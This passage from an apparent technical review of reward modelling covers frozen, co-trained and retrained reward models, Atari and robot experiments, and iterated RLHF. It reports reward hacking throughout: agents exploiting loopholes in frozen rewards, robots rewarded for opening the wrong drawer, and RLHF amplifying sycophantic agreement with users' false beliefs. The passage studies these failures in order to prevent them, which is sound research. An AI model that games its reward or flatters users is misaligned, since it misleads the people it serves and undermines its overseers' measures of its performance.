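A reward model learns from people's labels on the behaviour of whichever agent was running at the time. Labels on a beginner's play contain little information about skilled play, and vice versa. As an agent improves, a reward model that is accurate at one stage of training can therefore become inaccurate at the next.

Developers handle the reward model in one of three ways. A co-trained reward model keeps learning from new labels while the agent trains. A frozen one stays fixed throughout the agent's training. A retrained one is refitted in rounds, each time with labels on the newest agent's behaviour. Freezing takes the fewest resources. It also lets researchers train a new agent, called a relearner, from scratch on the frozen reward to test whether that reward alone is enough to learn the task.

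### The co-training loop

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent's training, the labelling and the fitting of the reward model run side by side. Ibarz and colleagues added an expert's demonstrations and put the steps in a fixed order:

1. An expert records demonstrations, and the policy learns to imitate them.
2. The imitating policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
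3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached.
5. The agent plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards, while the reward model stays fixed.
6. The annotator compares random pairs of clips from the new play.
7. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, old and new, and the loop returns to step 5.

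A full run consisted of 500 rounds of steps 5 to 7, or 50 million agent steps. The agent also learned from stored past play, and the software recalculated the rewards for that play with the newest reward model. A correction to the reward therefore also changed what the agent learned from past play.

Labelling slowed as training progressed. The number of comparisons per round was roughly proportional to 5 / (5 + T), where T is the number of steps so far in millions, so it halved after 5 million steps and ended at an eleventh of its starting value. For the 6,300 comparisons after the initial 500, that means about 50 in the first round and 5 in the last. Christiano and colleagues used a similar schedule, as a compromise between having a good reward model early and being able to correct it when the agent reaches new situations.

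### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues tested whether later labels mattered by gathering every comparison at the start of training instead. The resulting agents performed poorly. The situations an agent meets change as it learns, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

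A beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so comparisons between a beginner's clips would teach mostly that missing is bad. This probably explains the endless rallies. They are much better than losing nearly every point, so the early reward did improve the agent's play, but it contained too little information about winning to take the agent any further.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a reward model that was frozen after an initial period and then used to train the policy. In the simulated robot tasks, the initial period consisted of random exploration. The frozen model worked where the early data already captured the true reward. In one robot run, however, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable in the task while true performance collapsed. Because only one run failed this way, the average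 over runs barely changed, and a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the failure.

These researchers had reason not to keep updating the reward model, because it learned from an environment reward signal that contained an exploitable bonus, and with further training it would have learned the bonus too. New data improve a reward model only if the labels reflect what the designers want.

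### Nine Atari games with live feedback

Ibarz and colleagues tested their loop on nine Atari games, mostly with simulated feedback. An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and three shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Some runs also used automatic labels, which marked the expert's clip as preferred whenever it was paired with a clip of the early agent. The table shows average scores for runs with the full schedule and automatic labels. The last column gives scores for the same learning algorithm when its reward was the true game score.

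| Game | Expert | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

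The agents did better than pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, even with about 1,100 comparisons. The researchers describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the human was weak at both. The expert never won a game of Pong, and the agent's average at Enduro was well above the expert's best score of 803. In Breakout, the agent's average of 85 also beat the expert's best of 79, although the researchers did not count this as superhuman. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, which the expert never did.

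In five of the other six games, the agent with the true reward also fell short of the expert, so a perfect reward model would probably not have been enough. The exception is Hero, where the agent scored well above the expert with the true reward but only about half the expert's score with the learned reward. This comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, since the annotator gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

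Demonstrations helped the agent in some games and held it back in others. Without them, agents made no progress at Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a beginner almost never scores and an annotator has nothing useful to compare. At Enduro, agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them. Throughout training, one term favoured the expert's actions. When the researchers gradually removed it, scores rose at Enduro and fell at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Automatic labels similarly held the agent back in Breakout, where they trained the reward model to rate play without tunnelling more highly.

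### Freezing a reward that had worked

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, although having the finished reward from its first step should have made the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score fell sharply.

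A shortage of labels can't explain the failure, because the frozen model had learned from the whole run's comparisons, more than the co-trained model had seen at any earlier point. But those comparisons all came from one agent's history. When that agent began to exploit an error, the annotator saw clips of the exploit and marked them as worse, which lowered its predicted reward. The new agent trained on the frozen model took a different route through the game and found other errors, which went uncorrected because labelling had stopped.

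Live feedback takes time to work. If a fraction s of the agent's clips show an exploit, a random pair contains one such clip and one ordinary clip with probability 2s(1 − s). When 1 per cent of clips show the exploit, about 2 per cent of pairs are useful in this way. With five comparisons a round, the annotator would see one useful pair every ten rounds on average, or every million steps. Once the exploit fills half the clips, half the pairs are useful, and the annotator would see an average of two or three a round. This fits the co-training results, in which the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. The researchers found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward.

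They also noticed that the learned rewards matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A slightly mistimed reward can be harmless in ordinary play and still be exploitable. Suppose a model gives the reward for a key just before the player picks it up. The first agent takes the key and moves on, but a new agent trained on that model could repeatedly step towards the key and back to collect the reward again.

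Live feedback also cannot correct an error that the annotators share. Human annotators of Montezuma's Revenge penalised deaths, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Human feedback did clearly worse than simulated feedback in all three games, and better only in Beam Rider. The annotators gave feedback throughout training, and more of the same labels would have reinforced the wrong reward.

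### Better first agents, worse relearners

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes a learned reward fail when a new agent is trained on it. They used HalfCheetah with simulated feedback, and every run had 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents, called relearners, on each.

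Longer training improved the first agent but made the relearners worse. HalfCheetah's true reward is little more than forward speed, so task difficulty does not explain this result. An agent's performance when trained alongside a reward model is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward can be used to train other agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data had become too concentrated. In an example with 1 million steps, the compared clips covered the whole range from bad to good running. In one with 8 million, the first agent improved so quickly that most clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad to good. The reward model could then fit the differences between good gaits while giving poor guidance to a new agent that couldn't yet run well. The relearners' true returns would fall whether the reward model guided them poorly or they exploited an error in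 it, so these returns alone can't confirm the explanation.

Their explanation seems compatible with T-REX, even though T-REX got its best HalfCheetah policy from the latest set of recordings. T-REX's ranked recordings always included worse running for comparison. Late data seem to help unless they displace the early data, in which case they seem to hurt.

The same researchers got a contrary result in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. More training for the first agent did not harm the relearners, which did slightly better than the first agents. Yet the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, the distance between rewards that Tien and colleagues also used. McKinney and colleagues think that a first agent in such a simple world either finds the best policy in each round or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room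 for gradual decline. The result may also be due to the test, because they calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward rather than training it by trial and error, so it never had to find its way out of a badly labelled region.

Another grid had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inside room. The first agents seldom left that room, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room, and the reward network gave some outside squares high rewards by accident. With a single network, some relearners did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its first agent, and the first agents performed about as well as they had with one network.

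To see why averaging helps, suppose one network's learned rewards for 200 unvisited squares are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest will be about 2.7. If five networks have independent noise, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a largest value of about 1.2. An inside square with a learned reward of 2 would therefore rank below the highest unvisited square under the single network, but above it under the average. Real networks that learn from the same comparisons share some of their errors, so averaging them usually helps less.

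### Discriminators frozen at convergence

Freezing causes a more basic problem in adversarial imitation. GAIL commonly uses the reward −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. Once the policy matches the expert, D is ideally 0.5 for every step they take, so the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, at each of those steps. A new agent trained on the frozen reward could earn this by surviving, and would get no information about the task.

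In places that neither the expert nor the final policy visits, the trained discriminator will not output exactly 0.5, but its outputs are left over from earlier training and can be unreliable. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier as they train on new data. Early in training, the discriminator learns to distinguish an unskilled policy from the expert. Hundreds of updates later, after a long period of training only on near-expert behaviour, it may no longer be able to do so, and it can then give a new agent the wrong rewards from the start.

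Other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. In an example from *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an agent had to reach the centre of a flat area, and an expert demonstrated four routes. A standard method, which raises the reward of expert behaviour relative to everything else, gave high rewards only close to those routes, so a new agent that started elsewhere got no useful signal about which way to go.

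Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. The policy takes a learning step on the current reward. The algorithm then compares the new policy's actions with the expert's and adjusts the reward so that the step would have brought the two closer. Since the policy explores as it learns, the reward has to be useful away from the expert's routes as well. In difficult tests with new starting points and goals, the method had more than twice the success rate of the alternatives. But it still aims to reproduce the expert's actions, so it makes a reward easier to learn from but does not train it to rank better behaviour above the expert's.

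### Retraining in rounds

With language models, developers often retrain the reward model in rounds because collecting labels continuously is awkward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the newest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between the answers in each pair. A new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained on it for 6,000 steps.

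In each round, researchers must decide which comparisons to train the new reward model on, whether the old reward models should still contribute to the reward, and where the next policy should start.

| What to carry over | Option | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Highest gold scores |
| | Equal samples from every round, no larger in total than one round | Slightly better than the newest only |
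| | Newest round only | Much better than after one round |
| Reward model | Newest only | Much better than after one round |
| | Average of all the models' scores | About the same as the newest only |
| | One model with averaged parameters | About the same as the newest only |
| Starting policy | The original imitation policy | Most reliable |
| | A blend of the last round's starting and final policies | Steady improvement, but still behind |
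| | The last round's final policy | Average gold score no higher than zero |

Pooling helped most when the policy had moved 50 to 200 nats from the imitation policy. Past about 200 nats, a policy trained on the first round's reward model collapsed to negative gold scores, while the fourth round's policies kept positive scores with every way of combining comparisons. These results support Gao and colleagues' calculation that retraining would delay the decline.

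The size of the pooled set probably accounts for most of its benefit. By the last round it had four times as many comparisons, while the equal samples, which also mixed early and late behaviour, gained only a little. A single round had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000. When each reward model had 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

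Improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every option. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, not only the averages. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions grew again once the policy had moved far enough from the imitation policy. Each new reward model covers the previous policy's behaviour, but the next policy can go beyond that behaviour.

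There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the rounds of retraining will settle. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produces gives the same model back. Known results guarantee steady convergence to such a model only if a small change in the reward causes a small change in behaviour, and strong optimisation breaks this condition. If two answers have learned rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, a policy that maximises the reward always picks the second. Raising the first reward by 0.02 would make it always pick the first.

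The choice of starting policy mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, the answers became less varied and the policy had little left to explore, so even a better reward model could not repair it. Restarting from the imitation policy avoids this but discards what the policy had learned and limits how far training can get in one round. These were very small models, and blending worked better with the larger reward model, so the trade-off may differ in current systems.

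### When new data fail to correct the reward

Retraining can reduce an exploit without teaching the reward model that the exploit is bad. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the preference data favoured answers with an unwanted bias, and the first rounds of training made nearly every answer biased. For the next round, the best policy answered 2,560 new prompts four times each, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the researchers added these rankings to the old data. Later rounds amplified the bias less. Because s in the earlier formula 2s(1 − s) was close to 1, most of the new pairs had the bias in both answers, and they diluted the old pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. The reward model therefore got weaker evidence for the bias but little direct evidence against it. The policies gained less in overall quality too.

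Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce errors. A policy's behaviour determines what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence. The policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and those outputs then dominate the next training set. Their remedy changes the reward for an output y to

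r(y) − γ ( r(y) − U(y) ) g(y)

where r is the learned reward, U is the true one, g(y) measures how strongly training on y would change the learned reward, and γ sets the size of the correction. If an answer has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of 2, with g = 4 and γ = 0.1, its adjusted reward is 5 − 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 3.8. An underrated answer gets a bonus. Developers don't know U, so a practical version estimates the error from how predictions changed between two successive reward models.

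In a simulation with a known true reward, ordinary retraining approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it, while corrected retraining reached it. With a language model of 1 billion parameters, the correction that used a simulated judge's true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The practical version won 55 per cent of such comparisons, and nearly half of all its comparisons were ties, so its advantage is small.

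Both experiments had conditions that make collapse likely. The simulated reward model kept only the latest 50 samples and received five new ones per round, so it discarded each sample after ten rounds. In the language-model experiment, only the reward model's last layer was trained. Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and that a larger one made ordinary retraining work much better. They also carried each policy over from one round to the next, which was the worst-performing option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Retraining is probably much safer with data pooled across rounds, a capable reward model and a policy that restarts each round.

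The labels must still come from a reliable source. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy, but warns that they still need some external grounding because they can otherwise settle on shared shortcuts.

### What early, late and pooled estimates get right

Luo and colleagues compared reward estimates from different stages of GAIL training on HalfCheetah, saving the discriminator every five iterations. They separately trained an agent on the true reward, kept its behaviour from every stage, from stumbling to fast running, and scored all of it with each saved discriminator. Early discriminators were better at telling poor running from the expert's, while late ones were better at telling good running from the expert's. The latest gave poor running a higher reward than good running, so an untrained agent that maximised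 this reward would have learned to run badly.

Their method averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators. To test it, they trained new policies on four robots under altered gravity and measured the fraction of updates in which the learned and true returns moved in the same direction, which would be about 0.5 by chance.

| Robot | Final discriminator | Final discriminator, also trained on stored old behaviour | Average of saved discriminators |
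|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Averaging explains only part of the results, because the method also removes information about how the robot's body responds to its actions, which matters when gravity changes. But saving more discriminators generally improved performance on HalfCheetah, so the older ones helped.

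A reward estimate from early in training therefore helps a beginner get started, while a later one helps choose between skilled policies. An agent that already imitates the expert can do without much of the early information, which is one reason restarting from an imitation policy suits language models. An agent retrained from scratch needs both early and late information, which pooled data or averaged rewards can provide.

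Pooling has a limit for an agent meant to surpass its expert, because the pool extends only to the best behaviour anyone has labelled. An agent that improves on that behaviour again relies on the reward model's extrapolation. Fresh labels can check the new behaviour soon after it appears, which a frozen reward model cannot do, however varied its training data.

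## Which errors in the reward a policy exploits

Reinforcement learning magnifies some errors in a reward model and has little effect on others. The harm an error does depends on how often the policy already produces the misjudged behaviour and on how the mistaken reward compares with the rewards for the policy's other behaviour. Overall accuracy measures neither, so it is a poor guide to which reward models are safe to train on.

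### How a KL penalty reweights behaviour

Suppose training maximises the expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. If the policy is free to take any form, the best one gives each outcome x the probability

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where p₀(x) is the outcome's probability under the initial policy, r(x) is its learned reward, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. The proof is short. For any policy q, the quantity that training maximises equals

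β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so p is the best policy.

In this example, a robot is told to open the middle drawer. At first it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, opens the wrong drawer 15 per cent of the time, and fails in some other way the remaining 65 per cent. The learned rewards for these outcomes are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The table shows the best policy as the penalty weakens. Its last two columns repeat the calculation with a reward of 0.85 for the wrong drawer.

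| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Success (wrong drawer scores 0.85) | Wrong drawer (scores 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 28% | 10% | 47% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

At β = 0.2, success and wrong-drawer openings have both become more common and the other failures less common, even though the wrong drawer scores less than success. As β shrinks, an outcome becomes more common while its reward is above the current policy's average. That average starts at 0.395, well below the rewards for success (0.8) and the wrong drawer (0.7). By β = 0.2 it has reached 0.71, and wrong-drawer openings have just begun to decline. If the wrong drawer's reward were 0.85, wrong-drawer openings would eventually replace success, and true performance would rise and then fall, as it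 did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

In practice, outcomes of the same kind receive a range of rewards. The multiplier is then the average of their exp(r/β) values, which a few very high scores can dominate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this result to explain why language models often agree with a user's false belief more after training on human preferences. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0.6. Answers that agree average 0.5, with 95 per cent scoring 0.45 and 5 per cent scoring 1.45. At β = 1, the multiplier is 1.82 for correcting and 1.70 for agreeing, so agreement becomes rarer. At β = 0.2, the multipliers are 20 and 79, so agreement becomes much more common. Comparing average rewards therefore correctly predicts which behaviour becomes more common when optimisation is weak, but can give the wrong answer when it is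 strong.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether comparing the average rewards of agreeing and corrective answers predicts the effect of best-of-n sampling, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, and on the rest it produced less. They had calculated the averages on answers from a different language model, which makes this a fairly demanding test.

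### Success and error rising together

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of robots and people. From video frames and a written instruction, it predicts how far the task has advanced, whether it has succeeded, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. Some training examples paired a recording with the instruction for a different task and set the target progress to zero, so that doing the wrong task well would earn nothing. In one experiment on a real robot, training on Robometer's rewards raised success from 20 to 85 per cent. Training on rewards from an older model, RoboReward, reached only 55 per cent, because that model often gave its highest reward for mistakes such as picking up the wrong object.

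Robometer had a similar fault. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this reward model to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. They recorded a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at this task and opened the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator supplied these measurements, and the reward model had no access to them.

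The robot ran a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing the noise in steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations, and it initially succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Each training run used PPO and 5,040 attempts. The table shows the average change in percentage points, measured on 512 fixed test scenarios.

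| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with the published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion of the task | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 points under true completion could easily be due to chance. Since the policy, task and algorithm were the same in every row, the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-drawer openings. The success rate improved in every row, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have noticed them.

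Successes and wrong-object failures both increased mostly because the robot made fewer failures of other kinds. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared each test scenario before and after training. Over five runs, 302 attempts changed from another kind of failure to a success, and 189 changed from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure. Only 45 changed from a success to a wrong-object failure.

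The fault also appeared when the simulation-trained policies were run on a physical robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on true completion in 10.0 per cent. Success rose from 10.8 per cent for the initial policy to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with true completion. The 95 per cent interval for the gap in wrong-drawer openings is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion policies did.

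### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

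The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer told apart from successes with an AUROC of .914. This gives

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, which raised Robometer's average accuracy. They also lowered the policy's average reward, which made the wrong drawer attractive by comparison. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, and 0.32 for all attempts.

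The researchers rescored attempts with different instructions to find out what Robometer had learned. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the reward disappeared. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer had learned to recognise drawer opening but not to tell which drawer the instruction meant. The mismatched instructions in its training data probably didn't help because most described a different activity. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

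### A prediction made before training

The reweighting formula requires only the initial policy's behaviour and the rewards for that behaviour, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions in advance. In their second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by position and largely ignored colour. Stacking the decoy more often therefore meant stacking the target less often, and the relevant comparison was between the rewards for stacking each cube.

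When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher rewards to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the target in the first position, decoy stacks averaged a reward of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks. Over three runs, decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, target stacks averaged 0.73, and the formula predicted no increase in decoy stacks. Training on Robometer then eliminated them too.

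In a third arrangement, the target was back in first position, but some attempts had a blue decoy that Robometer rarely mistook for the target. Decoy stacks disappeared. The researchers had expected this because the policy made one choice of position for both colours, and the combined rewards favoured the target's position. A separate calculation for each colour had wrongly predicted that the near-red decoy would gain on the target.

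These tests show that the choice of comparison matters. After the swap, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so a developer who compared the two would have predicted an increase in the error. To choose the right comparison, the researchers had to know how the policy picked its cube, which they learned by swapping the cubes and watching the policy.

A more restricted experiment let the policy choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, which made the formula nearly exact. Across 26 cases, each a drawer run or a stacking run tested with one colour of decoy, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89. Some of these runs resembled the example in which the wrong drawer scores 0.85. In one of them, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

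### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, both success and wrong-drawer openings had already risen at the first checkpoint, and both continued to rise as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the reward, using a method that required no labels:

1. When an attempt ends, restore the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores.
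2. Move every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position.
3. Render the eight images again and give them to Robometer with the original instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. The average reward for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion did. The error disappeared in the stacking arrangement where it had reached 69 per cent, and success there rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer openings were 10.8 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent under the original reward.

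Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset was responsible. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer.

The method needs a simulator, or at least some way to produce an image of the scene with some objects put back. It also hides side effects from the reward model. A robot that knocked over an unnamed glass on its way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the glass would be upright again in the new images. The method could also do worse on tasks that require moving an unnamed obstacle, since the images would show the robot's arm passing through it.

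### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

The reweighting formula describes where training ends if it reaches the optimum, but real training may stop long before that. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the path that training takes under policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Each output has a score, and the policy turns scores into probabilities. In the simplest case they analyse, the score of output y changes at the rate

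p(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

Outputs with above-average rewards gain probability, but common ones gain it much faster than rare ones. Reward errors can therefore be classified by their effect on training.

| Error in the learned reward | Effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful | Maximising the reward leads to the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling reward | Harmful | The policy settles on it and takes a long time to leave |
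| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best output | Training makes the output rarer anyway |
| An output that the initial policy almost never produces gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time | Its influence is proportional to its tiny probability |
| A common, mediocre output gets too low a reward | Can help | The policy no longer settles on it |

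The last row is surprising. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 per cent, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so each output's score initially rises at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. The rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre output, eight times the best output's 0.05. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time. The policy's average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best output is so rare that it has hardly any influence on training.

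If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward drops to −0.9. The best output's score now rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre output's score falls. Training on this incorrect reward therefore reaches the best output sooner than training on the true one.

Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the best output's starting probability, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training on the mistaken reward takes at most a constant times 1/p. The ratio between these limits grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer increases it by a factor of only about 2.9, though the actual ratio may grow faster. The result also assumes that learning about one output reveals nothing about another. If the mediocre and best outputs have much in common, rewarding the mediocre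 one can help the policy find the best one, as when a robot gets credit for opening the right drawer halfway.

The researchers tested the idea on language models that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one. In the main example, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward taught both quickly while the all-or-nothing reward failed, so withholding partial credit is risky when complete successes are rare.

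### The same reward model with different policies

Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Accuracy in the table is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranked in the same order as ArmoRM. The other columns show the change in true reward after training, and their values are best compared within a column.

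| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | +0.38 | +0.28 | +0.24 | +2.19 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | +0.46 | +0.37 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | −1.95 | +0.22 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.40 | +0.33 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

The internlm2 reward model was more accurate than seven of the other 12, but it ruined two of the four policies. In comparisons judged by a GPT model, the trained Llama-3.2-1B beat its untrained version less than 1 per cent of the time. With OLMo-2-1B, however, internlm2 produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate but did reasonably well with every policy. No single accuracy figure for a reward model could have predicted these results, because the outcome depended on which policy it trained.

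Shang and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary accuracy with a harm-aware version. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer's learned reward is below the policy's average, since training would make that answer rarer anyway. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It also would not have prevented the worst failure, which occurred with the internlm2 reward model and Llama-3.2-1B. The harm-aware accuracy there was 85.0 per cent, higher than that of four reward models that improved the policy.

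### What to measure before training

Luo and colleagues turned their findings into a check for use before any training:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenarios.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they would replace.

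The check required between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, which is few enough for people to label by watching videos. It was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. This is a strong record for two tasks and one kind of error. However, the researchers knew which error to look for, and a developer with a new task would first have to list the plausible ones.

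Two additions would make the check more useful for strong optimisation. Developers could weight each attempt by exp(r/β), using the β they plan to train with, and add up the weights for each outcome. This would show when a few very high scores reverse the direction the averages indicate. They could also look at how often the best outcomes occur. If mediocre outcomes are far more common and receive nearly as much reward, Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests that training may stall.

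### Behaviour missing from the initial policy

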